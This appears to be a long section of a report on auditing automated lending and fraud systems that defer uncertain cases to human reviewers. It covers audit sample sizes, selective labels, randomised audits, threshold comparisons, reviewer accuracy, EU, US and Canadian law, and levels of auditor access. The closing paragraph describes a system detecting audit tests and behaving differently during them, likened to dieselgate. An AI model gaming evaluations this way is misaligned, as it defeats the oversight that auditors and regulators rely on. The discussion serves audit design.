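An auditor can measure how deferral affects people without access to the model if the audit trail records how and when each case ended and the auditor knows which group each applicant belongs to. The sample sizes below give an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference at the usual 5% significance level.

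| Measure for each group | How to calculate it | Example of a difference | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | Deferred applications / all applications | 20% and 25% | About 1,100 applications |
| Time to resolution | Days from application to final decision | 2 days, with a standard deviation of 5 | About 100 deferred applications |
| Abandonment rate | Deferred applications that the applicant gave up / all deferred applications | 10% and 20% | About 200 deferred applications |
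| Final outcome | Loans granted / all applications | 78% and 73% | About 1,160 applications |

For the three rates, the number needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases.

Differences in deferral rates are hard to detect for small groups. A group that makes up 2% of 1,000 monthly applications has 240 applicants a year. If everyone else's deferral rate is 20%, the auditor needs about 170 applicants from the small group to detect a rate of 30%, which takes nine months. Detecting a rate of 25% takes about 600 applicants, or two and a half years. Until then, the auditor should report a range rather than conclude that there is no difference. Sahoo and colleagues leave out a group's error rate if the system answered fewer than 25 of its cases, but 25 cases are still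 too few for a precise estimate. If 5 of 25 applicants give up, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 39%.

Abandonment is the easiest of the four measures to leave unrecorded. An applicant who stops replying may never formally withdraw, so the file can stay "pending" for years and never count as a failure. The lender should record a case as abandoned after a set period without a reply, such as 60 days, and note the last document it asked for. Open cases also distort average waiting times, because an average over finished cases leaves out the people who are still waiting. A simple solution is to report the share of deferred applicants without a decision after 14 days.

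Reason codes can help locate the cause. If recent arrivals mostly have scores between the thresholds, the lender may need better data about them. If they mostly lack documents, the lender may be asking for ones they can't easily get. If they wait longer than other applicants with the same reason code, the delay probably comes from the review queue. Sargeant and colleagues also propose logging how uncertain the model was, whether that triggered a warning, and whether and why the officer agreed with the prediction. An auditor could then check whether officers override favourable predictions more often for some groups.

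### When nobody recorded the group

Detecting such disadvantage requires knowing who belongs to which group, and lenders often don't record race, religion or disability. Even organisations that collect such data may receive it too late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) found that demographic information arrived late for nearly three in four patients in a nationwide US health data set. The delays varied by race. They distorted national estimates of disparities only slightly, but the effect varied more between states and between medical practices.

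The lender could guess each applicant's group from names and addresses, but even a low error rate can distort the result for a small group. Suppose a method classifies 95% of people correctly and the group makes up 20 of 1,000 applicants. The method finds 19 of them but also wrongly adds 49 of the other 980. If the true deferral rates are 45% for the group and 20% for everyone else, the auditor would measure about 27% and 20%, a gap of 7 percentage points instead of 25.

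A safer design is to ask applicants for this information, let them decline, and have an independent body store the answers, linked to each application only by its number. Neither the lender's staff nor its model would have access to them, and the auditor would receive only totals by group. People who decline may differ from those who answer, so the auditor should also report the deferral and abandonment rates of those who decline.

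The lender can also start by splitting the results by what it already records, such as age, postcode, length of credit history and the number of blank fields. Splitting them by length of credit history would reveal much of the harm to recent arrivals without asking where anyone was born. In the Alzheimer's study, the largest shortfalls were among people at high clinical risk, so an auditor who checked only demographic groups would have missed most of them.

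## What can the record show about whether the decisions were right?

Deferral and abandonment rates show how a system treats people. Whether its decisions were correct depends on what happened afterwards, which the lender sees for only some applicants. The table uses invented figures to track the 1,000 applications from one month.

| What happened to the application | Number | What the lender knows two years later |
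|---|---|---|
| System approved | 600 | 570 repaid, 30 defaulted |
| System refused | 150 | Nothing |
| Officer approved after deferral | 160 | 144 repaid, 16 defaulted |
| Officer refused after deferral | 60 | Only that the officer said no |
| Applicant gave up after deferral | 30 | Nothing |

The system decided 750 applications by itself. At least 30 of those decisions were wrong, because 30 borrowers defaulted. Even a complete and unaltered log can't show how many of the 150 refusals were wrong. The system's selective risk, its error rate on the cases it decides, could therefore be anywhere from 30/750 (4%) to 180/750 (24%).

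### Outcomes that the decision hides

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the difficulty that a decision can determine whether its outcome is observed. In bail cases, for example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges with an algorithm and addressed this problem partly by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Its simulation suggested that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime.

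Lending records have a further gap. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that a default is visible only if the lender approved the applicant and the applicant accepted the terms.

Refused applicants are usually riskier than approved ones, so the lender would be too optimistic to assume that they would have repaid as often. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that even among people who got loans, those who only just qualified defaulted 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in their group.

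Comparing only applicants with similar files is better, but it requires two conditions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out. The recorded information must account for who was selected, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of selection. The lender's automatic refusals meet the first condition, since the score and the rule fully determine the route, but not the second, because the system approves nobody below 0.40. Officers approve some applicants of most kinds, so their decisions largely meet the second condition. They may fail the first, because officers may act on things that no record contains, such as a remark on the phone that the applicant's employer is closing. The paper's method can then give only a range for the error.

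The gap can also persist when the model is retrained. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a setting in which a model's threshold determines which outcomes are available to train the next model. If the lender's model wrongly scores royalty earners below 0.40, the lender never sees any of them repay, so the new training data contain no evidence of the mistake.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using experts' verdicts in place of missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the agreement reflects knowledge. But ten loan officers who share a mistaken belief about royalty earners will also agree, and the lender's files will contain no evidence of the mistake.

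*The Selective Labels Problem* describes a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers to avoid guessing at missing outcomes. Suppose two officers each receive 100 deferred files at random. The lenient one approves 80, of whom 12 default, and the strict one approves 60, of whom 6 default. The analyst takes the lenient officer's 80 borrowers and removes the 20 that the model rates riskiest. If only 3 of the remaining 60 defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes. The method cannot show how the 20 applicants refused by the lenient officer would have turned out.

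### Why a replay can't count the errors of a new threshold

Replaying old scores under a new rule shows exactly which cases would change route, but how much it shows about errors depends on the direction of the change. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment data showed whether the AI system was right to refuse loans that the loan officers had approved, but there was no such data for applicants the officers had refused and the system would have approved.

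Suppose the lender considers lowering its approval threshold from 0.80 to 0.75. In the replay, 100 applications fall in that band, all of which went to an officer. The officer approved 70, of whom 6 defaulted, and refused 17, while 13 applicants gave up. The new rule would approve all 100 automatically, and between 6 and 36 of those approvals would be wrong, because the record doesn't show whether the 30 applicants who got no loan would have defaulted. A report that the change "adds 100 approvals with a default rate of 8.6%" would be applying the rate for the 70 people the officer picked to all 100.

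Even those 70 outcomes may not show how the borrowers would have repaid without a review, because the review can affect repayment. In *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, Burlando, Kuhn and Prina studied a digital lender in Mexico and found that doubling a loan's delivery time from ten to twenty hours reduced the likelihood of default by 21%. Some of the deferred borrowers in the record may have repaid because they had several days to think.

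Raising the threshold leaves a smaller gap. In the earlier example of 1,000 past loans, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 would have sent 150 approvals to an officer. The lender knows that 20 of those loans went bad, but not how many of the 20 the officer would have caught.

Past rule changes can supply some of the missing outcomes. Until the end of February the lender approved everyone who scored 0.70 or above, so it has repayment records for people between 0.75 and 0.80 whom no officer selected. These records are the best evidence it has on the proposed change, provided that applicants and the economy are still much the same. Either may have changed, and Khoei (2025) found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, defaults on car loans with automated underwriting rose substantially relative to those underwritten by humans.

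### Randomised audits

A randomised audit checks cases selected at random with a known probability, however they were routed. The lender eventually learns whether approved loans are repaid, so it mainly needs to sample refusals. Suppose it picks 30 of the 150 refused applicants at random, gives them loans anyway, and 3 repay. Each of the 30 represents five refusals, so about 15 of the 150 refusals were wrong. Adding the 30 approvals already known to be wrong gives an estimated selective risk of (30 + 15)/750, or 6%. The 95% interval is about 4.4% to 9.3%, much narrower than the 4% to 24% range from the log alone.

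The other 27 borrowers default. At the earlier costs of 100 per bad loan and 5 per review, this audit costs 2,700, as much as 540 reviews. The lender could reduce this cost by making the test loans small, or by testing only applicants just below the refusal threshold, though it would then learn only about that group. A second officer could re-examine the refusals for almost nothing, but that would add only another opinion, without showing whether the applicants would have repaid.

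Payment fraud suits randomised audits better, because an investigator can often establish whether a payment was fraudulent whichever route it took.

### Deng's framework for fraud decisions

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses such audits to decide which payments a system may handle alone. A model gives each payment a fraud score, so here a low score is the safe one. The system approves payments at or below a lower threshold, blocks those at or above an upper threshold and sends the rest to an analyst. The two possible errors are approving a fraudulent payment and blocking a legitimate one, and the organisation sets a separate limit on the rate of each.

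Deng first proves that the records alone can't show that today's error rate is within any limit below 100%. Suppose a bank automatically approves 10,000 payments today and will learn which were fraudulent in three months. Whether none of them is fraudulent or all of them are, the bank has the same scores, past audits and past outcomes today. It therefore makes the same decisions and issues the same certificate that its error rate is within the limit, which is false if all the payments are fraudulent.

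Nobody thinks the second world is likely, but the short proof shows that a claim about current errors always depends on an assumption about how fast outcomes can change, and that this assumption has to come from outside the records. The certificates described earlier avoided this problem through the assumption that future cases come from the same population as the checked ones.

Deng makes the assumption explicit and charges for it:

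1. The bank audits each payment with a known probability, whatever its route.
2. It uses an audit only once the true answer is available.
3. For each candidate threshold, it counts the errors in a time window chosen without looking at them, and calculates an upper limit on the past error rate.
4. It adds an allowance for drift, which is the most the error rate could rise per month multiplied by the average age of the evidence in months.
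5. It automates the action only if the total is within the limit. Everything else stays with analysts.

A second theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that every region the bank automates this way stays within its limit. The guarantee accounts for the number of thresholds and periods tested. It requires truly random audits and an error rate that rises no faster than the allowance.

Suppose the limit is 1% and auditors find 4 frauds among 1,000 randomly audited approvals. The exact binomial upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.91%, so the bank could automate if the evidence were fresh. If the evidence is three months old and the bank allows for a rise of 0.2 percentage points a month, the total is 0.91 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.51%, and the payments go back to the analysts. With evidence of this age, the bank could keep automating only if it assumed a rise of less than 0.03 points a month.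 Deng's own formula gives a higher bound, about 1.10% before any allowance for drift, because it also covers error rates that respond to earlier outcomes. Under that formula, even fresh evidence would not justify automation.

Lending has a much longer delay. If defaults take a year to appear and the lender pools six months of loans, the average age of the evidence is 14.5 months. Drift at the same 0.2 points a month adds 2.9 points. The lender's certificate for a threshold of 0.85 had an upper limit of 4.4%, so the total is 7.3%, above the 5% ceiling.

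### What the tests of the framework showed

Deng tested the method on three public data sets without allowing for drift. The workload figure includes both audits and reviews. The two percentages for each data set add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated cases.

| Data set | Audit rate | Limit on wrong approvals | Automated | Reviewed or audited by people | Approvals that were wrong |
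|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 10% | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.38% |
| ULB-Worldline, card payments | 20% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.013% |
| Elliptic++, Bitcoin transactions | 30% | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.93% |

Individual results can differ a good deal from the averages by chance. On the card payments, the automation rate ranged from about 33% to 96%, depending on which transactions were randomly selected for audit.

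Auditing more cases can reduce the work left for people. On the online payments, auditing 5% of cases left people with 27.0% of the workload because there was too little evidence to automate much. Auditing 10% reduced their share to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6% because the audits themselves took up the analysts' time.

The allowance for drift is the most important choice in the method. When Deng allowed the error rate on online payments to rise by 0.05 points a day, automation fell from 84.4% to 5.4%. But setting the allowance too low risks wrong authorisations. In simulations where the true error rate was slightly above the limit, ignoring drift led to a wrong authorisation in up to 99.96% of trials, compared with about 4% when the allowance was correct. The records are little help in choosing the allowance. Deng tried to derive one from past audits and got values roughly 8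 to 16 times the error limit, because there were too few audits to support a tighter one.

Deng simulated all the audits by hiding the known answers for the transactions used, drawing a random sample and revealing its answers after an artificial delay, so the tests didn't include mistakes by analysts. A simpler policy, which set its threshold once from early audits, also kept the average rate of wrong approvals below the limit on all three data sets, and it automated more decisions on two of them. The tests show that Deng's method is workable and how much automation it can give up, but they don't show that its extra caution prevented any errors.

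The certificate is also based on the number of payments, not their value. In the card data, fraud's share of the approved value was about three times its share of the approved payments.

Deng's example of a stored record would be useful to an auditor. For one day of online payments, it lists 6,643 audits, on average 15 days old, with 85 errors. The recorded upper limit on the error rate is 1.906%, against the permitted 2%, with no allowance for drift. The system approved 2,777 payments and sent 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approvals. An auditor can work out from these figures that the threshold would have failed if the bank had allowed for the error rate to rise by as little as 0.007 percentage points a day.

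### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

A recorded threshold also allows a natural experiment called regression discontinuity. Applicants who score 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly alike, but the lender sends those at 0.79 to an officer and approves those at 0.81 immediately. If their later outcomes differ sharply, the routing is the likely cause.

Suppose 12% of applicants just below 0.80 give up, compared with 3% just above it. The analyst would fit one line to the cases below the threshold and another to those above, then measure the gap between the lines at 0.80, which here is 9 percentage points. But some applicants above 0.80 go to an officer because they want more than €50,000. If the share sent to review falls from 100% to 10% at the threshold, the effect of review is 9/0.90, or 10 percentage points, for applicants whose route depended on the threshold. Statisticians call a design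 with such exceptions "fuzzy". A simple comparison would need about 130 applicants on each side to detect a gap of this size reliably.

Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, explain what has to hold. Without the change of route, average outcomes would not jump at the threshold. This fails if applicants or staff can nudge a score over the line, or if something else changes at the same score, such as the interest rate. An analyst can look for warning signs:

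- a jump in applicants' age or income at the threshold;
- a suspicious cluster of scores just above it;
- an apparent effect at a score where the rule doesn't change;
- a result that depends on how wide a band of scores the analyst uses.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that the comparison is valid. The lender's rule history provides a good version of the third check. In February, 0.80 wasn't a threshold, so that month's applications should show no jump there.

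Cattaneo and Titiunik illustrate the method with a study of 156,028 emergency patients, in which Goulden and colleagues tested whether the contrast dye used in some CT scans damages the kidneys. Doctors usually ordered a scan with the dye when a blood test for clots exceeded a cutoff. Patients above the cutoff were about ten years older on average than those below it, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, but the age difference was much smaller close to the cutoff. The estimated effect of the scan on long-term kidney function was −0.4 units, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to 4.0. This is no evidence of harm near the cutoff, although the interval does not rule out some harm.

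Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied the method to an automated system with three routes. Facebook's classifier scored comments for violence and incitement, and two thresholds determined whether the system left them up, hid them or deleted them. From 412 million comments, the study compared those scoring within 0.05 of each threshold. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, even by other people, while hiding one had small and statistically insignificant effects. A platform could use such a result to assess whether its lower threshold is useful. The study doesn't show whether the deleted comments broke the rules, and it measured later rule-breaking by counting further moderation actions.

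Regression discontinuity doesn't remove the selective labels problem. The lender can't compare defaults on either side of 0.80, because below it only the applicants an officer approved have loans. It needs an outcome it can observe for every applicant. *Business Microloans for U.S. Subprime Borrowers* (Fracassi, Garmaise and colleagues) used the survival of the applicants' firms and found that start-ups that received loans were far more likely to survive. *Are Psychometric Tools a Viable Screening Method for Small and Medium Enterprise* (Arráiz, Bruhn and colleagues, 2018) used credit bureau data from Peru and found that a psychometric test with a pass mark raised loan use by 54 percentage points among applicants without a credit history and didn't worsen repayment. Most of the new borrowing came from other lenders, so the bank's own files wouldn't have shown it.

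The results apply only near the threshold. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2017), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, found that taking an expensive loan lowered the credit score of the average applicant to a British lender but did not affect the scores of applicants at the margin of approval. Likewise, an effect measured at a threshold of 0.80 may be a poor guide to the effect on people who score 0.45.

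An analyst also has to use the score that determined the original route, so the record must keep it. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) warns about hospital alarms that recalculate a patient's risk many times, because an alarm changes the patient's care and therefore the later scores. The lender has the same problem when an applicant sends an employer's letter and the score rises from 0.72 to 0.83. An analyst who used the final score would place that applicant among those who never needed a review.

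### How good are the human reviewers?

Deferral improves decisions only if the person who receives the case judges it well, and the log provides little evidence of whether they do. If officers depart from the model's leaning in 5% of deferred files, they may be agreeing with a good model or clicking "approve" without reading. At 30%, they may be catching errors or adding their own. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges tend to treat noise as a signal, which would produce many overrides and no benefit.

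Repayment eventually shows whether an officer was right to override a low score and approve an applicant, but it can't show whether an officer was right to refuse an applicant with a high score, because no loan was made. An officer who is too harsh therefore leaves less evidence of error than one who is too lenient.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a trial that randomly assigns which cases come with the machine's recommendation can measure the difference in error rates between the two groups, even though it can't measure either group's error rate. For example, officers could decide 1,000 deferred files with the score on screen and 1,000 without it, with the files assigned at random.

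| | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 680 |
| Of these, defaulted | 56 | 68 |
| Of these, repaid | 644 | 612 |

Officers who saw the score made 12 fewer bad loans and approved 32 more applicants who repaid. Because the files were divided at random, both groups should contain about the same number of applicants who would repay, so officers who saw the score must have wrongly refused about 32 fewer. In total they made about 44 fewer errors, although nobody knows how many applicants either group wrongly refused. This estimate assumes that showing the score affects repayment only through the officer's decision.

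Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed about 1,900 cases from a trial they ran at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A tool used age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge saw its recommendation in only some cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it, and in 24.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Applying the tool's recommendations without a judge would generally have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble.

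This result and the favourable simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues concern different algorithms and different measures of error, so neither establishes whether people or machines judge better in general. The trial does show that greater agreement with the machine is not evidence of better decisions. A lender would have to run its own trial to find out whether its decisions had improved.

There is no standard test of whether the decisions were right, because audits of how people work with AI systems have no good benchmarks, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026). A cheap partial check is to give a random sample of deferred files to a second officer who sees neither the score nor the first verdict. If the two officers disagree on 20% of the files, at least one of them is wrong on each of those, so their average error rate on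 the sample is at least 10%. It could be much higher, because both may be wrong on files where they agree.

### Scoring the whole path

READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues used in their hospital audit, counts a deferred case as a success only if the reviewer resolves it correctly. The reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is coverage, a is the share of automatic decisions that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewers get right. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the test cases that it decided without review. With the assumed reviewer accuracy of 90%, R = 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86%.

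Chatrath and colleagues had correct answers for every case, so they could replay many thresholds and count the AI system's errors exactly, which the lender can't do. Their statistical confidence applies only to the cases the AI system decided, not to the assumed 90%.

The assumption looks generous, because the two clinicians in the related test agreed on only 80% of cases, so their average accuracy on those cases can't have been above 90%. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, 15 of the 16 systems meet the 76% reliability target. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, three of those 15 miss it, including GPT-5.4. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needs reviewers who are right at least 80.5% of the time, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet 5.

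One of the 15 systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met the target only by sending every case to a person. Another, GLM-5.2, sent 10.9% of cases to review and missed the target. It would have missed even with perfect reviewers, because too much of the result depended on its own decisions.

Chatrath and colleagues also note that reviewer accuracy can change with the rule. A stricter rule may leave people with harder cases, so accuracy measured under one threshold may be wrong for the next. When a reviewer steps in while an agent is still working, the intervention affects everything the agent does afterwards. Replaying saved runs can't reproduce those effects, so the operator has to run the new rule or simulate it.

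To use the formula, the lender has to decide how to count applicants who give up. Suppose the system is right on 94% of the 750 applications it decides, and officers are right on 85% of the 220 deferred files they finish. If the lender applies the 85% to all 250 deferrals, including the 30 applicants who gave up, the whole path's reliability is 91.8%. If it counts those 30 as failures, the figure is 89.2%.

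## What do laws and standards require, and what access does a reviewer need?

Laws that entitle people to an explanation mostly apply to decisions, and it isn't clear that sending a file to a loan officer counts as one. An applicant who gives up during the review may have no refusal to challenge. The EU's new logging rules don't mention scores or thresholds, so they require less than an auditor would want.

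### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The lender's model therefore falls under the rules for high-risk systems, while a payment filter like the one in Deng's study generally wouldn't. Not every AI system used in a listed sector is high-risk, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out.

The strict rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit models, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Another law firm, Cooley, says the main reason was that technical standards were late. It also says that a type of system lawfully on the market before the deadline is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly.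 A lender that raises its approval threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 might say that the design is the same, although the change affects who gets a loan without a review.

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation. The text published by the European Commission does not mention scores, thresholds, policy versions or reason codes. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a watchlist. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

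A lender could log only the time and route of each application and claim to comply. A regulator could object that nobody can identify a risky situation from such a log. The general wording supports the regulator's argument, but the lender can't determine from it in advance which fields would be enough.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for much of the analysis an auditor would want. Detecting a higher deferral rate in a small group can take nine months of applications or more, and many defaults take longer than six months to appear. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires, so a bank may have to keep them for longer.

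The words "under their control" can leave gaps when a lender buys its model. Piernot noted in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds behind a result. If only the vendor knows which version produced 0.72, the lender needs a contract that requires the vendor to record the version and share it.

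Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated. If the system defers an application to an officer who then refuses it, the lender should therefore explain why the system deferred and what the officer relied on. An applicant who gave up before the officer decided has a weaker claim, because the lender can say that it never reached a decision.

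### What the logging standards add

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a system built to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced in October 2026 the citation of EN 18286, which covers quality management for high-risk AI.

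The two logging standards are less advanced. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for public comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft.

The European standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027, six months before the credit deadline. To save time, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary procedure under which AI standards can skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well. If they do, comments from the consultation have to wait for the next edition. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for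 AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised this with the Commission in November.

The draft text of CEN's *prEN 18229-1* defines traceability for the whole system. An authority or the provider should be able to verify from the logs that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The lender might meet this definition by showing that Credit model 5.2 ran all day on ordinary loan applications. The definition doesn't mention applicants, who need to know what happened to their own files.

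The draft is more helpful in two other places. It also counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event, which could cover an application that never gets a reply. For irreversible harm, it requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. That rule is better for harms that emerge slowly than a flat six months.

ISO/IEC 24970 comes closer to a decision record. Under the November 2025 draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a log can include inputs, outputs and decisions, such as approving a transaction. An entry can also record that a user overrode the system or that a value crossed a threshold. Other triggers for logging include unusual inputs, signs of bias and model drift. Most of this is optional, because the developer chooses which events to log according to risk. But the developer must explain and justify the criteria for that choice in the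 technical documentation, so if routine deferrals aren't logged, an auditor can ask why.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, lists the information that entries must contain under the same draft, including error codes, severity, failed operations, fallbacks, escalations, times and component identifiers. These fields suit a software crash better than an ordinary deferral, in which nothing has failed. A lender that follows the draft should therefore define every routing decision as an event and add the score, thresholds and policy version itself.

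### Does a deferral count as a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. The lender might argue that neither provision applies when the system defers a case, because a person makes the final decision.

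In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. A lender may meet that condition if its loan officer sees "72% likely to repay" and refuses the loan after 20 seconds. If the record leaves out what the officer did, the lender would have no evidence in court of how much the officer relied on the score.

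The other objection is that no human takes part in the routing itself. A two-day wait is hardly comparable to a refusal, but a three-month wait that causes someone to lose a house purchase might be. The wording of Article 22 does not settle the question, and the answer would probably depend on the consequences for the applicant.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

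A controlled rerun can provide that kind of explanation. If the lender stored the default value and can still run the model, it could tell the applicant behind record 48,213 that filling in the blank employment field would have led to automatic approval.

US credit law applies more directly to three-way routing. Under Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so "below 0.40" would not be an adequate reason.

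The official commentary to Regulation B covers applications in a "gray band", where the score leads to neither approval nor refusal. If an officer refuses such an application, the reasons given must come from both the scoring and the officer's assessment. The lender therefore must keep the factors behind the score even when a person made the final decision.

A deferral is not in itself a refusal under Regulation B, but the 30-day limit stops a lender from leaving a complete application in the queue indefinitely. If documents are missing, the lender can send a notice that lists them and sets a reasonable deadline. An applicant who doesn't respond to the notice may never receive reasons for a refusal. Regulation B also requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months, about four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

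Bank supervisors treat the same systems as a source of risk to the bank. In Canada, Guideline E-23 from the federal supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers AI models at federally regulated banks and insurers, which must keep an inventory of their models, rate each one by risk, review it and monitor it. The guideline does not give applicants a right to an explanation. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that these companies had less than a year to prepare to show regulators how their AI makes decisions.

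The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency established the US approach to model risk in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, though a bank has to check for later revisions. The 2011 guidance treats frequent overrides, in which staff reject a model's output, as a possible sign that the model needs rebuilding. However, a bank that widens its deferral band will record fewer overrides even if the model is no better, because officers now decide the doubtful cases from the start. A supervisor should therefore look at the deferral rate alongside the override rate.

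The answers below are interpretations of the rules, and a court could disagree with them.

| Rule | Must the lender explain a deferral to the applicant? | Must it explain a refusal that follows? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably not, unless the delay itself has serious effects | Yes, if the system's output contributed and the effects are serious enough |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Possibly, if the delay has serious effects | Yes, if the officer relied heavily on the score |
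| US Regulation B | No, but the lender must meet the 30-day limit or send a notice of missing documents | Yes, with reasons from both the score and the officer |
| Canada's E-23 and US model-risk guidance | No, but the supervisor can examine how the bank uses deferral | No, though other laws may require it |

### What each kind of access allows

A right to an explanation helps one applicant at a time. An auditor assessing the whole system needs access to more than individual explanations, and researchers disagree about how much more.

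Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors can't rely on "black-box" access, in which they only send inputs and observe outputs. Queries can miss rare failures, give misleading results and reveal little about which component is at fault. They recommended "white-box" access to a model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to information such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

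Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead proposes black-box access as the minimum for every auditor, partly because it protects trade secrets and makes audits easier to standardise. Under their proposal, further access should depend on the claim the auditor is testing. The two positions are compatible if auditors report only the conclusions that their access can support.

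More recently, Vadlamani and colleagues observed that competition is making AI companies more secretive, which makes black-box methods more attractive. They also noted that a company's own staff typically have full access, regulators and trusted outside auditors can see at least some of the internals, and independent researchers and users can usually only send queries. No one group can find every failure, because users may encounter some that internal tests miss.

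For routing, access to the model's weights is less important than this debate might suggest, because the thresholds, the order of the checks and the review queue are all outside the model. An auditor could have every weight of Credit model 5.2 and still not know why application 48,213 went to an officer.

| Access | What the reviewer can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the system routes invented applications, and whether changing one detail changes the route | Whether real applicants get the same treatment |
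| Records only | How often the system defers each group, how long people wait and how their cases end | Whether the recorded routes follow from the rule, and whether records are missing |
| Records with replay | Whether each route follows from the stored score and rule, and which cases another threshold would move | Whether the score was genuine |
| Model and data | Whether the model produces the stored scores, and which inputs change them | Whether the inputs were true, and whether refused applicants would have repaid |
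| Independent outcome data | How many decisions were wrong, if the data include a random sample of refusals | Which error rates are acceptable, and for whom |

Each row assumes the reviewer also has the access in the rows above it, except for queries, which an auditor can make without seeing any records.

A system can evade a query-only audit by detecting the test and behaving differently during it. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen's "dieselgate" scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Similarly, a lender could treat applicants with no credit bureau entry as probable tests and approve them more generously. An auditor who also had the lender's records could check whether the lender applied the same policy version to test and real applications.

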